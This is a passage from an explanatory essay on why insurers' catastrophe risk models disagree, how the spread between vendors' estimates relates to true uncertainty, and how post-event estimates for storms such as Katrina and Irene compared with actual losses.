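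AIR's update revised most of the same parts of the model as RMS's did. Vaughn Jensen of the broker Willis Re lists them in *Understanding the Patterns & Complexity of U.S. Hurricane Model Changes* (Jensen, 2012) as the wind field, surface friction, inland filling, the event set and the vulnerability functions. Yet AIR said that its overall view of hurricane risk had not changed. After Ike, three vendors each reached a different conclusion about inland risk.

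Prices changed less than the model did. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011) reported that reinsurance prices for large American property insurers rose by a little over 10% in June and July 2011, and that an executive at Munich Reinsurance America attributed much of the increase to version 11 of the RMS model. Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012) puts the rise at 5% to 10% between April and July, after disasters worldwide that would have pushed prices up anyway. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable* (2012) reported that by January 2012 the effect was smaller than many had expected.

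Investors in catastrophe bonds lose money if a large enough disaster strikes. Peter Nakada, an RMS executive, wrote in Intelligent Insurer's *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011) that under RMS v11 the expected loss on hurricane bonds had doubled on average, to roughly twice what rival models gave. The bonds kept trading at their old prices. He inferred that investors trusted the models to rank bonds by risk but decided how much return they needed in some other way, perhaps by intuition.

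At the Louisiana hearing, a questioner told RMS that it had been off by 50% the year before. The company would not say that it had been wrong, only that new data and new science had changed its view of the risk. That is a fair answer, but an insurer who held one vendor's estimate in 2010 had no idea how far it was about to move. RMS's AAL for Texas homes rose by 76% from one version to the next, while the four vendors' AALs for the Texas association's coastal properties were never more than 57% apart. The comparison is loose, because one figure covers a whole state and the other a strip of coast, but one vendor's estimate can clearly change as much between versions as two vendors' estimates differ.

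### Finding the cause of a gap

An insurer whose two models disagree should first check that both are estimating the same losses. RMS did this for Louisiana by comparing the old and new versions of its model on a hypothetical set of identical houses, one in each postal code. Because both versions used the same houses, any difference in their results had to come from the software.

A catastrophe model can be very sensitive to a few entries in the building data. Born, Dumm and Johnson (2023), in *Epistemic uncertainty in catastrophe models*, ran a model on the 34 buildings that stood on the California State University campus at Northridge when the 1994 earthquake struck. They varied the buildings' locations, heights and materials, and the list of simulated earthquakes the model used. Their main result is that accurate information is critical for some inputs, such as whether a building is all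 steel. The inputs also interact, so an insurer cannot safely test them one by one and add up the effects.

Results also differ because users choose different settings, such as whether to include demand surge or to accept the vendor's assumptions about average properties. The reinsurer TransRe (2015) calls this implementation uncertainty. Version 11 had an option to count the part of storm-surge damage that wind insurers end up paying. According to Guy Carpenter, many insurers were uncomfortable with the default and did not use it, so two companies with the same model and the same houses could get different results.

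Once the property data and settings match, the remaining gap comes from the models, and swapping one component at a time shows where. The example below uses one house and two invented models. In model A, a damaging storm strikes in 2% of years with a gust of 100 mph, and the vulnerability function gives 10% damage at 100 mph and 18% at 110 mph. In model B, the storm strikes in 2.5% of years with a gust of 110 mph, and the function gives 12% and 25% damage at those two speeds. The loss cost per $1,000 of insured value is the frequency times the damage times $1,000.

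| Component swapped | Model A with B's component | Model B with A's component |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $6.25 |
| Storm frequency | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Wind speed | $3.60 | $3.00 |
| Vulnerability function | $2.40 | $4.50 |

Wind speed is the largest cause of the gap in both columns, but its share depends on which model is changed. Putting B's wind speed into A closes 38% of the $4.25 gap, while putting A's into B closes 76%, because B's higher frequency and steeper function magnify the effect of any change in wind speed. The safest approach is to run all eight combinations of the two models' frequencies, wind speeds and functions.

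Watson and Johnson (2004), in *Hurricane loss estimation models*, built 324 hurricane models from published components by combining nine wind models, four surface friction models and nine damage models in every possible way. They tested these against reported losses from Hugo and Andrew, then calculated annual loss costs for North Carolina and Florida. The open models that performed well on past storms still differed about as widely as the commercial ones, whose loss costs often varied by a factor of three or more. Trade secrets therefore can't be the main reason that vendors disagree, and a good match with a few past storms does little to narrow the range of estimates.

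Johnson later added three ways of estimating storm frequency, one of which used a climate model. This gave him 972 combinations to compare with the five models then submitted in Florida. In *Hurricane Modeling, Tracking and Damage Prediction* (Johnson, 2009), he put the choice of components, "especially wind field", first among the reasons that models vary. He added that the results are sensitive to differences in the meteorological inputs that are smaller than anyone can measure.

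Earthquake researchers have done something similar within a single model. The United States Geological Survey's hazard model for California represents each scientific doubt as a set of alternative branches. In *Assessing the value of removing earthquake-hazard-related epistemic uncertainties*, Field, Milner and Porter (2020) calculated how much the estimate of California's AAL would improve if scientists settled each doubt. Their mean estimate was $3.94 billion, with a 78% chance that the true figure was more than 10% away. The most influential doubt was about how strongly the ground shakes, the earthquake equivalent of the wind field.

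Only some disagreements between models are evidence of epistemic uncertainty about the hazard. RMS and AIR estimated that a warm ocean would increase the number of major hurricanes reaching the Gulf coast by 33% and 10% respectively. They were answering the same question, so the difference reflects ignorance about hurricanes. The same is true of differences over inland filling and over vulnerability functions in places with few claims. But if one insurer uses long-term rates and another uses near-term rates, their results should differ because they are answering different questions. A mistyped revenue figure, like the one in the London cyber comparison, is an error. Not knowing the details of a roof is also ignorance, but only about that roof, and an inspection can resolve it.

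Insurers can match the data and settings themselves. Swapping components is harder, because vendors keep much of how their models work secret. Dusseau and colleagues could therefore suggest causes for KCC's low flood estimate in Florida but could not measure them.

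## What part of the uncertainty does the spread measure?

An insurer can measure the spread between vendors' estimates even if it can't trace the gap to its cause, but the spread probably understates the uncertainty. Each vendor's estimate has its own margin of error, which a comparison of the estimates leaves out. And if every vendor is wrong in the same direction, their estimates can be close together but far from the truth.

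According to Guy Carpenter (2011), vendors came under pressure at a 1997 conference in Bermuda to quantify the uncertainty of their 1-in-100 losses, and none was willing or able to. In 2011 the broker knew of only one place where vendors had done so publicly, their filings to Florida's hurricane commission.

### Within each model and between them

Suppose an insurer has three models and no reason to prefer any of them. It picks one at random, then draws a loss at random from the range which that model gives around its estimate. The variance of the result (the square of its standard deviation) splits exactly into two parts:

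total variance = average variance within the models + variance between the models' estimates

This formula can be applied to the Florida figures that Mao compiled for the 1-in-250 loss under the 2011 standards if each vendor's 95% interval describes a normal distribution. Each vendor's standard deviation is then the width of its interval divided by 3.92.

| Model | Estimate | Width of 95% interval | Standard deviation | Variance (squared $bn) |
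|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | $93.9bn | $9.8bn | $2.5bn | 6 |
| EQECAT | $100.5bn | $97.0bn | $24.8bn | 613 |
| RMS | $86.3bn | $45.0bn | $11.5bn | 132 |

The average variance within the models is 250, and the variance between the three estimates is 34, or 12% of the total of 284. The total corresponds to a standard deviation of $16.9 billion, but an insurer who looked only at the three estimates would have found $5.8 billion.

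The 12% is not very reliable, because most of the 250 comes from EQECAT's very wide interval. If all three vendors had filed intervals as wide as AIR's, the part between the models would have been 84% of the total. The share would have been 20% with RMS's width and 5% with EQECAT's. Guy Carpenter compared the same vendors' margins for the 1-in-100 loss and concluded that the vendors had used "dramatically different assumptions and/or methods" to compute them. It also thought all three margins were too narrow, one of them by a huge amount. If so, the true share is probably below 12%, because wider margins would increase the part within the models without changing the spread.

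The spread picks up some model risk, which a vendor's interval mostly misses. AIR Worldwide (2011) defines model risk as the "shadowy" possibility that the modeller's basic view of the process is wrong, and distinguishes it from parameter risk, which arises because the modeller must estimate the numbers in a model. A vendor computes its interval inside its own model, so the interval can cover parameter risk but covers little model risk. Two vendors with different basic views of hurricanes will tend to estimate different losses.

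### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Subtracting one vendor's estimate from another's removes any error that both make. Four vendors estimated the 1-in-100 loss for the Texas windstorm association's buildings in November 2024. Their estimates were about right on average if the true loss was $6 billion and all too low if it was $9 billion, but the spread between them is the same either way.

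Each model's error has two parts, one common to all the models and one specific to that model. If a single model's total error has variance s² and any two models' errors have correlation r, the common part has variance rs² and each model's specific part has variance (1−r)s².

The common piece drops out of every difference between models, so the variance that an insurer should expect to see among the estimates is only

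s²(1 − r).

If the insurer averages N models, their own pieces partly cancel, and the variance of what remains of them is (1−r)s²/N. The common piece goes into the average untouched. The error variance of the average is therefore

s²(r + (1 − r)/N).

When r = 0, averaging four independent estimates halves the error, which is a textbook result. When r = 1, every model gives the same answer, so the spread is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

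The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association published four 1-in-100 losses for November 2024, under long-term rates. Their average is $5.97 billion and their standard deviation is $0.95 billion. For any assumed value of r, dividing the square of the standard deviation by 1 − r gives s², and the second formula then gives the error of the average.

| Assumed r | Typical error of one model | Typical error of the average of four |
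|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.9bn | $0.5bn |
| 0.5 | $1.3bn | $1.1bn |
| 0.8 | $2.1bn | $2.0bn |
| 0.9 | $3.0bn | $2.9bn |

The average of the four vendors' estimates has a typical error of 8% if their errors are independent, but about 33% if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.8. A typical error here means one standard deviation, which the actual error would exceed about a third of the time.

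In the second case, where r = 0.8, replacing four models with a hundred would lower the typical error of the average only from $1.96 billion to $1.90 billion. This is why combining models can give a "false sense of security", as Mao's slides warn actuaries.

Four models are too few to estimate even the standard deviation precisely. If their errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval around the $0.95 billion estimate runs from about $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion. An insurer with only two models gets a much less precise estimate.

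The four outputs alone don't show which row of the table applies. To find r, an insurer needs a value for s from another source, most obviously the vendors' own margins. In the Florida filings, the three estimates have a sample variance of 51 (dividing by two instead of three, as the formula for the expected spread requires) and an average stated variance of 250, which implies an r of about 0.8. But using RMS's margin alone would give about 0.6, and AIR's is so narrow that no positive r fits. Even if the errors were independent and of the stated sizes, three estimates would fall this close together about one time in four.

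### Why the vendors' errors are probably alike

The models can err in the same direction mainly because all the vendors rely on the same short hurricane record. If the past century happened to be quiet in Texas, every model's loss estimates there will tend to be too low.

Averages from short loss records are also more likely to be too low than too high. In *RMS Model Use & Uncertainty* (2012), RMS employees Ericson and Mitas simulated loss histories of different lengths for the whole North American hurricane market, using a model with an AAL of $13.2 billion. For the shorter histories, the median of the averages was well below $13.2 billion. Most short histories lack the rare enormous storm, so their averages are too low, while the few that contain one have averages that are far too high. Vendors fit their models to the features of storms and not directly to losses, which should weaken the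 effect. It still suggests that an error the models share because of the record is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate.

The vendors also rely on the same science, so if a published wind formula is wrong, several models can contain the same error. The models show no spread for a loss that they all leave out. Ericson and Mitas listed volcanic eruptions, landslides, subsidence and tsunamis as perils for which the industry had no model in 2012. An insurer with three models would have found no spread in its tsunami losses, because all three put them at zero.

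The rest of the case is more circumstantial. The industry is small, and people such as Karen Clark move between firms. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many modellers have done this, so it's hard to say how much it matters. Florida's common standards and reference list of past hurricanes are a sensible way to catch bad models, but they probably also make the good ones more alike.

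Vendors also find it uncomfortable to be the outlier, as RMS did with version 11 in 2011. Ericson and Mitas's slides from 2012 list questions they expected from clients, including whether RMS was backing down on version 11 and how a client could convince its rating agency of a view of risk that differed from the standard one. A vendor that expects such questions has more reason to recheck results far from its competitors' than results close to them. RMS did release version 11, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. But if it moves estimates at all, it narrows the spread without any new knowledge about hurricanes.

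### What a century of storms can support

It is possible to estimate s without relying on the vendors. In *Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization*, Miller (1999), who worked at Guy Carpenter, started from the roughly 210 hurricanes that had made landfall in the eastern United States in the previous hundred years. He asked how much a model's results would have changed if the same climate had produced a different set of 210 hurricanes.

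Ideally, one researcher would have rebuilt a commercial model for each alternative storm history, but that would have taken far too long. Instead, he ran one commercial model on a portfolio of insured property and fitted a smooth curve to its distribution of losses per storm. He drew 210 storm losses at random from the curve, fitted a new curve to them, and did this 500 times. Then he combined the 500 curves with the uncertainty in the number of hurricanes per year.

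He did this for three portfolios, each spread over a large part of the country. Between the 1-in-80 and the 1-in-1,000 levels, the 90% interval ran from about half to about 2.5 times the model's estimate. Almost all of this uncertainty came from the size of the loss when a hurricane strikes, and very little from the number of hurricanes. The average in the record is 2.07 hurricanes a year, with a standard error of 0.16, or 8%.

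Miller calls his result a lower bound because the procedure assumes the rest of the model is correct, including the damage curves and the type of curve he fitted. He supported the result with a rough check. About 14 of the 210 storms would have passed close enough to damage a given spot on the coast. A count of 14 has a standard error of just under 30%, which gives a 90% interval of plus or minus 50%. The check agrees with the lower end of his range but falls well short of the upper end, so the factor of 2.5 depends on the curve-fitting alone.

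Miller's paper also shows how a stated margin can omit a larger source of uncertainty. In 1997 the insurer USAA arranged a catastrophe bond, which the rating agency Duff & Phelps assessed with AIR's model. The bond's expected loss was 0.72% a year, and the agency's 99% confidence level was 0.18 percentage points, or 25%, higher. Miller found that this margin covered only the noise from simulating a finite number of years. For equivalent slices of his own three portfolios, the shortness of the hurricane record put the 99% level 190% to 230% above the estimate. Simulating four times as many years would have halved the 25% margin. Halving the margin due to the short record would have required four times as many years of real hurricane data, or another three centuries.

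(AIR's narrow Florida interval in 2011 may have a similar explanation. Its standard deviation is about 3% of the estimate, which is roughly the noise to expect from a simulation of 50,000 years. That is only a guess from the size of the number.)

Miller's interval provides an estimate of a single model's typical error, which the Texas calculation lacked. A normal distribution as wide as that interval would have a standard deviation of about 60% of the estimate. At a more cautious 50%, that error would be about $3 billion on the Texas association's 1-in-100 loss. A spread of $0.95 billion then implies an r of 0.9, the bottom row of the table. If the models' errors were independent and typically $3 billion, four estimates would fall that close together only about 4% of the time.

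This argument is rough, because Miller's portfolios were national and his model is from the 1990s. Vendors have since added evidence from outside the landfall record, such as RMS's simulated landfalls, which could make the true s smaller. But a single state has fewer storms than the whole country, which could make s larger. Guy Carpenter notes that sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. Texas has had only about 16% of the major hurricanes that struck the United States, and Florida about 30%, so the uncertainty from the record alone should be 2.5 times as wide for Texas as for the whole country, and 1.8 times as wide for Florida. The broker's crude estimate for a single county is twice as wide again.

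### Which errors a second model can reduce

Guy Carpenter divides a model's errors into four types, following a 1999 white paper by John Major that extended Miller's work on one of them, sampling error. Major added rough allowances for the other three types and got a range of 50% to 230% of the model's estimate for a national 1-in-100 loss. That range is about as wide as Miller's 90% interval, but Major expected it to contain the true answer only 68% of the time.

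Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* goes through the four types and asks what running several models does for each.

| Type of error | Example | What a second model does |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling: the data are limited | A century of landfalls | Adds other readings of the record and other damage data, but no more storms |
| Specification: the formula is of the wrong kind | The wrong family of curves for storm intensity | Lets independent mistakes cancel |
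| Nonsampling: the model leaves out something relevant | Looting, clean-up costs | Reduces it to some degree, where vendors leave out different things |
| Numerical: the calculation is approximate | Too few simulated years | Reduces it to some degree |

Guy Carpenter, a broker, recommends running several models in most cases, if not all. But it says the shortness of the historical record, which a second model cannot fix, is "the primary driver of uncertainty". When it combined two exceedance probability curves as an example, the uncertainty band around the result was only "a bit narrower" than the bands around the originals. The broker runs several models for its clients, so it had no commercial reason to play down the benefit.

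The paper says that using several models effectively increases the amount of data behind an estimate. That is fair for damage curves, because each vendor has collected insurance claims from different insurers. It is much less true of hurricane landfalls, because the vendors are interpreting the same list of landfalls.

Most of the sampling error is common to all the models, as is the error from anything every vendor leaves out, while specification error is largely particular to each model. The spread therefore mainly measures how differently modellers chose their formulas and filled gaps in the evidence, and it gives very little information about whether the past century was typical.

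### Climate models and the same problem

Climate scientists also compare models that may not be independent, and they have argued about it more openly than insurers. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project collects simulations from climate models around the world. Researchers often treat the range of results as the range of uncertainty, but nobody chose the models for that purpose. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that the collection contains models from whichever institutions had the resources and interest to contribute. Climate scientists call this an "ensemble of opportunity", and the term also describes the three or four catastrophe models that a broker happens to license.

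Climate modelling groups share literature, test data and even sections of code. Abramowitz and colleagues describe a 2018 analysis in which Boé counted how many whole components (atmosphere, ocean, land or sea ice) each pair of models shared. Sharing even one identical component made two models' results measurably closer. The same count can't be done for catastrophe models because vendors keep the details of their models secret.

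The climate record also allows a direct test of whether the models' errors are independent. If they were, the average of all the models should get steadily closer to the observations as more models are added. Knutti and colleagues reported in 2010 that this did not appear to happen in an earlier round of the project.

Models' errors may be correlated because the models share mistakes, but Abramowitz and colleagues discuss another explanation. The observed climate includes chance variation that even a perfect model could not reproduce, so every model's error contains the same chance component. In one version of this argument, two perfect and independent models would still have errors with a correlation of 0.5 when compared with observations. Likewise, when all the flood models miss the average of 47 years of insurance claims in the same direction, part of the shared error may come from chance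 variation in those years. Comparing models with actual losses can therefore make their mistakes look more alike than they are.

Abramowitz and colleagues also caution against treating all similarity between models as a fault, because good models ought to agree where the evidence is strong. Independence is valuable where observations are too weak to settle how a process works and modellers have to choose how to represent it.

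In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker looked for conditions under which agreement among models would show that a prediction is likely to be true, justify significantly more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. She concluded that agreement among the climate models of the time did not support any of these inferences for interesting predictions about future climate.

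The philosopher Corey Dethier disputes the usual diagnosis, arguing in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* that agreement needs very little independence to count as evidence. Suppose, in an invented insurance example, that a model puts the Texas 1-in-100 loss above $4 billion 90% of the time when the true loss is above that figure, and 30% of the time when it isn't. One such result triples the odds that the true loss is above $4 billion. Two such results multiply the odds by nine if the models are independent, but only by three if they are copies of the same model. The second copy adds no evidence, but it doesn't weaken the first result either. Models that partly overlap will multiply the odds by something between three and nine.

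Dethier's argument works for questions with a yes or no answer. He accepts that agreement is a poor guide when the possible answers overlap, as they do for the insurer's question about uncertainty. All four Texas estimates lie between $4.5 billion and $7.5 billion, and therefore also between $3 billion and $12 billion. Someone who reads the spread as the uncertainty prefers the narrow range to the wide one, but the estimates' agreement gives no reliable reason to do so.

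### When the spread is a lower bound

One defence of the spread is that it gives a minimum for the uncertainty, even if it doesn't measure all of it. If four competent teams can't agree to within $2 billion, the uncertainty can hardly be less than that. This is often right, and the formulas show what it depends on.

The expected variance among the estimates, s²(1−r), is never larger than s² as long as r isn't negative, so on average the spread understates the error of a single model. The spread of any particular four models can still exceed s by chance. With normal errors, the standard deviation of four estimates falls below s about 61% of the time if r is 0, about 89% if r is 0.5, and almost always if r is 0.8. The spread is therefore most dependable as a lower bound when the models share most of their errors, but it is then also furthest below s, typically less than half of s at r = 0.8.

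The spread sets a minimum for uncertainty about the hazard only if the models also estimate the same quantity with comparable skill. A gap caused by mismatched settings, data errors or one poor model doesn't set that minimum. If KCC's very low estimate for Florida floods comes from a crude treatment of storm surge, an insurer who knows that can reasonably set the model aside and be less uncertain than the spread implies.

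The bound is weaker for an insurer that uses the average of several models. Averaging removes some of each model's own error, so the average can be more accurate than the spread suggests. Under the formulas, the spread of four models understates the typical error of their average when r is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and overstates it when r is lower. Miller's interval implies an r of 0.9 for Texas, well above that threshold, but the four estimates alone are consistent with an r on either side of it.

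## Has the spread warned of the models' errors in real events?

Vendors publish loss estimates within days of a big disaster, and over the next few years the claims show the actual loss. If the spread between their estimates is a useful warning, the vendors should disagree most about the disasters they get most wrong.

The early estimates come from the same kind of software as the yearly risk figures, with a real storm in place of the simulated ones. Guy Carpenter's *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* (2019) describes two ways an insurer can get such an estimate for the property it insures. The vendor can map the wind or water from early measurements, and the insurer then runs that map through the model. Or the vendor can pick out storms in the model's simulated set that resemble the real one.

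### Katrina and Irene

Hurricane Katrina struck Louisiana on August 29, 2005. Three days later, PropertyCasualty360's *Guy Carpenter summarizes Hurricane Katrina* (2005) listed the first loss estimates from AIR, EQECAT and RMS, whose ranges all included $12 billion to $16 billion. Private insurers eventually paid $41.1 billion on home, car and business claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Katrina 5 Years Later* (2010), and about $3 billion more for offshore energy facilities.

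The same three firms published ranges for Hurricane Irene in 2011. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that RMS's range came out about two weeks after the storm and covered the gap between AIR's and EQECAT's. Property Claim Services (PCS), which surveys insurers about their losses, later put insured losses at $4.3 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Hurricane Irene Insured Loss Estimate Rises to $4.3 Billion* (2011).

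| | Katrina (2005) | Irene (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | $12bn to $26bn | $3bn to $6bn |
| EQECAT | $9bn to $16bn | $1.5bn to $2.8bn |
| RMS | $10bn to $25bn | $2bn to $4.5bn |
| Vendors' combined range | $9bn to $26bn | $1.5bn to $6bn |
| Later insured loss | $41.1bn | $4.3bn |
| Loss inside the combined range? | No | Yes |
| Highest midpoint ÷ lowest midpoint | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Later loss ÷ average midpoint | 2.5 | 1.3 |

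The vendors' estimates differed more for Hurricane Irene than for Hurricane Katrina, but their errors were much larger for Katrina. An insurer who took the spread as a warning would have expected the opposite. Two storms are too few to establish a pattern, but Katrina shows that three vendors can roughly agree and all be wrong by a factor of more than two.

Irene's loss fell inside the combined range partly because the range was so wide, with an upper end four times its lower end. The loss was 54% above the upper end of EQECAT's own range. RMS had time to see its rivals' figures, so its range may not have been an independent estimate.

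The Katrina estimates diverged, but late. On August 30, AIR narrowed its range to $18–25 billion because it had better data on the storm's track and strength (AIR Worldwide, 2005). RMS dated the start of the New Orleans flood to the same day, when the levees began to break. It raised its range to $20–35 billion on September 2, excluding the flood, and to $40–60 billion on September 9, including $15–25 billion for the flood (Insurance Journal, *New Orleans Flood Adds $15-$25B in Hurricane Katrina Insured Losses*, 2005). The AIR and EQECAT estimates still ranged from $14 billion to $25 billion (Investment Executive, *Katrina may cost insurers US$60 billion, predicts Risk Management Solutions*, 2005).

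The spread was then wide enough to be a good warning, but about 60% of New Orleans was still under water, so nobody needed a second model to know that something unusual had happened. AIR closed its file on September 28 with a final estimate of $26.1 billion, more than a third below what insurers paid. (In Verisk's *Through the eye of the storm*, a retrospective for Katrina's twentieth anniversary, the company, formerly AIR, says its flood work came within 5% of the eventual PCS figure. That is hard to square with the estimate it published.)

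### Too low more often than too high

Imelda Powers of Guy Carpenter plotted AIR's and RMS's post-event loss estimates for United States hurricanes against each hurricane's ultimate loss. More estimates fell below the ultimate loss than above it, and Guy Carpenter has seen the same bias worldwide.

Some of the shortfall comes from losses that the models leave out, such as landslides or damage to cars and yachts. Users can add an allowance for those. But Powers thinks the more persistent cause is the poor quality of early evidence. In the first week or two, wind readings are sparse and sources conflict. Survey teams can't enter every building, and they see missing roofs more easily than soaked interiors. She writes that updating the models cannot make up for this.

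Vendors share these handicaps, so their estimates will tend to be too low together, and comparing them will not reveal the error. For Katrina, knowing only that first estimates tend to be low would have been more useful than comparing the three ranges.

*Catastrophe Models* (2018), by the reinsurance broker JLT Re, reviewed estimates for major Atlantic hurricanes since 2004, about 15 events according to Lerner's *USA: Gaps in catastrophe risk modeling point to path forward*. The vendors did fairly well on ordinary windstorms with moderate losses and badly on Katrina, Ike and Sandy, where losses outside the models made up a large part of the total, possibly most of it. In Artemis' *Risk models challenged in estimating complex hurricanes losses*, JLT Re's David Flandro says it was not immediately apparent that the range of estimates narrowed over a storm's life or that the estimates always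 became more accurate.

JLT Re's grouping suggests a warning sign other than the spread. Most of the storms with large errors in their estimates brought water or other complications to crowded cities, which an insurer can often see at landfall. However, JLT Re sorted the storms after it knew how the estimates had turned out, so its categories probably look more useful than they would have been at the time.

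The 2017 season is the best case for the spread. Karen Clark & Co.'s *2017 hurricane season review and analysis* calls the wide disparity between the models' estimates perhaps the biggest surprise of the year. JLT Re judged the estimates for Harvey, Irma and Maria mixed, so in that year wide disagreement went with uneven accuracy. (Clark's firm reports that its own $70 billion for those three and Nate matched the actual losses well, but a vendor is not a neutral judge of that.)

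Some of the 2017 disagreement arose because the vendors counted different losses. AIR's figures for Harvey left out the federal flood program's losses, while RMS's included them. An insurer would have had to correct for that before using the gap to judge model uncertainty.

JLT Re also judged the estimates before the losses had settled, and as claims grow, an unchanged estimate can look accurate one year and too low the next. In August 2018 it found that neither AIR nor RMS had underestimated Irma, according to Business Insurance's *Cat loss estimate models being given more scrutiny*. Six months later, claims from Harvey, Irma and Maria were 17% to 26% above the original estimates, according to JLT Re figures reported in PropertyCasualty360's *Loss creep from major recent hurricanes threatens premium hike in Florida* (2019). PCS's first figure for Katrina, given in ISO's *Preliminary estimate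 puts insured losses from Hurricane Katrina at $34.4 billion* (2005), was also too low.

### Losses that no model contained

*The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (Naik, 2025) reports that the models of 2005 overestimated the strength of the New Orleans levees, underestimated the value of commercial property and did not fully allow for storm surge. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that AIR's model included surge but not inland flooding, since most insurers did not cover it. The flood was also worse than anyone had planned for because the pumps failed. *Report of the Catastrophe Modelling Working Party* (Fulcher, Archer-Lock and colleagues, 2006), written for British actuaries, attributes the failure to the loss of electricity and the evacuation of key staff. Comparing hurricane models could not have revealed this loss, because it depended on whether the pump operators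 stayed in the city.

Private insurers' policies excluded flood damage, but where a house had taken both hurricane winds and deep water, it was hard to tell which had done the damage. Mississippi's attorney general also sued to stop insurers from enforcing the exclusions. AIR Worldwide (2005) put the property damage from water at about $44 billion. Every 10% of that damage that private insurers had to cover would add $4.4 billion to their losses, so the total depended partly on courts and claims adjusters.

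Businesses also claimed for lost income. Roger Grenier of AIR and a colleague telephoned hotels to ask why their claims were so large when the buildings had suffered little damage. The hotels had closed because the whole region had shut down. Other errors came from the insurers' records, which, for example, misdescribed the riverboat casinos in Biloxi.

In January 2006 some analysts were saying that, according to most models, Katrina should have cost at most $10 billion, as Claims Journal's *Lloyd's Comments on Cat Models* (2006) reported. In the same article, the Lloyd's insurance market complained that estimates for the 2005 hurricanes had "varied alarmingly from model to model." The models may have disagreed a good deal while nearly all of them were far too low. If so, even a wide spread would not have warned insurers that the true figure lay above all the estimates.

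Katrina is the clearest example, but there are others. According to Guy Carpenter, models had not extended far enough to cover the magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan, in 2011 or the extreme liquefaction (shaken ground behaving like a liquid) in Christchurch, New Zealand. When Hurricane Helene flooded the mountains of North Carolina in 2024, the broker Jencap said that traditional models had concentrated on the coast and underestimated the potential for severe inland flooding.

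After each of these disasters, vendors tend to add what their models had left out, and then produce differing estimates of it. Even the thirteenfold gap between KCC's and Verisk's loss costs for Florida floods is an improvement on the time when hurricane models agreed because they left out much of the flooding. A spread that widens from one generation of models to the next may only mean that vendors have begun to estimate something they used to ignore.

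### How much, but not how often

A post-event estimate starts from a storm that has already happened, so it tests the vendor's wind or flood map, its vulnerability functions and its allowance for claims costs, but not the annual rates in the event set. A vendor could have estimated Katrina's loss exactly with a model whose annual rate for such storms was ten times too high.

Companies can also know what a disaster cost and still disagree about how rare it was, as the heads of AIR and RMS did after Katrina. The rating agency S&P estimated that the combined 2017 hurricane losses were close to a 1-in-40-year level for North Atlantic wind. According to Intelligent Insurer's *2017 cat losses revealed surprising differences in reinsurers' exposures*, S&P was surprised by how much the return periods reinsurers gave for their own losses that year varied, and did not think that differences in what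 they insured could fully explain the range.

The test is indirect even for damage because, as Guy Carpenter points out, vendors reconstruct each historical storm individually but generate the simulated ones by a standard procedure. If a vendor's maps of real storms put too much wind on one side of the track, its simulated storms may not have the same fault. Measurements of real storms can also be revised. Six months after Hurricane Michael hit Florida in 2018, the National Hurricane Center raised its estimate of the storm's landfall wind speed from 155 to 160 mph, reclassifying it from Category 4 to Category 5.

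When a loss occurs the year after a model has estimated it to be very rare, an insurer's reaction should depend on how much it trusted the model beforehand, according to the broker WTW's *Rethinking catastrophe model evaluation by getting out of Model Land* (2024). An insurer with a lot of confidence in the model would put the loss down to extreme bad luck and carry on.

In the Texas figures, a loss of $7.18 billion or more is a 1-in-100 event in Verisk's model and roughly a 1-in-190 event in Impact Forecasting's, so it is 1.9 times as probable under Verisk's model. If an insurer thinks the two models are equally likely to be right and such a loss happens next year, it should then think it about 66% likely that Verisk's frequency is the right one. A year without such a loss is evidence for Impact Forecasting's frequency, but so weak that it would take about 135 such years to cancel the effect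 of the one loss.

Fulcher and colleagues say that actuaries can reasonably test their usual estimates of average claims over five to ten years, but not an estimate of a 1-in-100 loss. A 1-in-250 loss will probably not happen in an 80-year lifetime.

### What a real test would need

Vendors' wind frequencies can already be tested in places with good weather records. Guy Carpenter compared how often one vendor's simulated storms brought winds of each strength to Heathrow Airport with reference curves from the scientific literature, and the vendor's figures fell within the curves' bounds. This check is useful, but it does not test damage estimates, and it is weaker for winds too rare to appear in the record.

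To test whether the spread predicts the models' errors, vendors would have to publish their estimates at a fixed time, say a week after each event, and leave them unrevised. They would all have to estimate the same quantity, such as private insurers' onshore property claims, excluding the federal flood program. The test would have to include ordinary storms, because a sample of famous failures would make the models look worse than they are. Several years later, someone independent would compare the estimates with the claims.

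Testing whether the spread predicts the models' errors would take many events. With 15, about as many as JLT Re had, the correlation between spread and error would have to exceed 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 events. At JLT Re's rate of about 15 major hurricanes in 14 years, collecting that many would take roughly 80 years, so the test would have to pool hurricanes with earthquakes, floods and wildfires around the world. Obvious additions to JLT Re's storms are Hurricanes Ida and Ian, which Insurance Business' *10 worst natural disasters in the US based on insured losses* puts at $36 billion and $54 billion, and the Los Angeles fires of January 2025.

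Testing the frequencies of very large losses requires pooling even more data. Suppose a vendor stated the 1-in-250 loss for 100 separate combinations of region and hazard, and recorded every forecast as its models changed. If the forecasts were right, about ten losses should reach those levels in 25 years, and the chance of seeing 20 or more would be less than 1%. If the true frequencies were twice as high, there should be about 20. Running the test on several vendors would also show whether they miss the same events, which is direct evidence of how much error they share.

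The calculation assumes that the 100 losses are independent, but a warm Atlantic could raise the risk in many regions at once. The result would also apply only to the 100 forecasts as a group, so an insurer in Florida would still not know whether its own 1-in-250 loss estimate was right.

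## How do insurers combine models that disagree?

An insurer with several loss curves cannot wait for claims to show which vendor is right, so it has to decide now how to use them. It can choose one model, adjust one to resemble another, average them, or keep the results separate and consider the whole range when setting its price. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014), the common practice among insurers at the time was to price policies with one licensed model and look at other vendors' results when the reinsurance broker supplied them. Those that averaged models for every account were mostly reinsurers.

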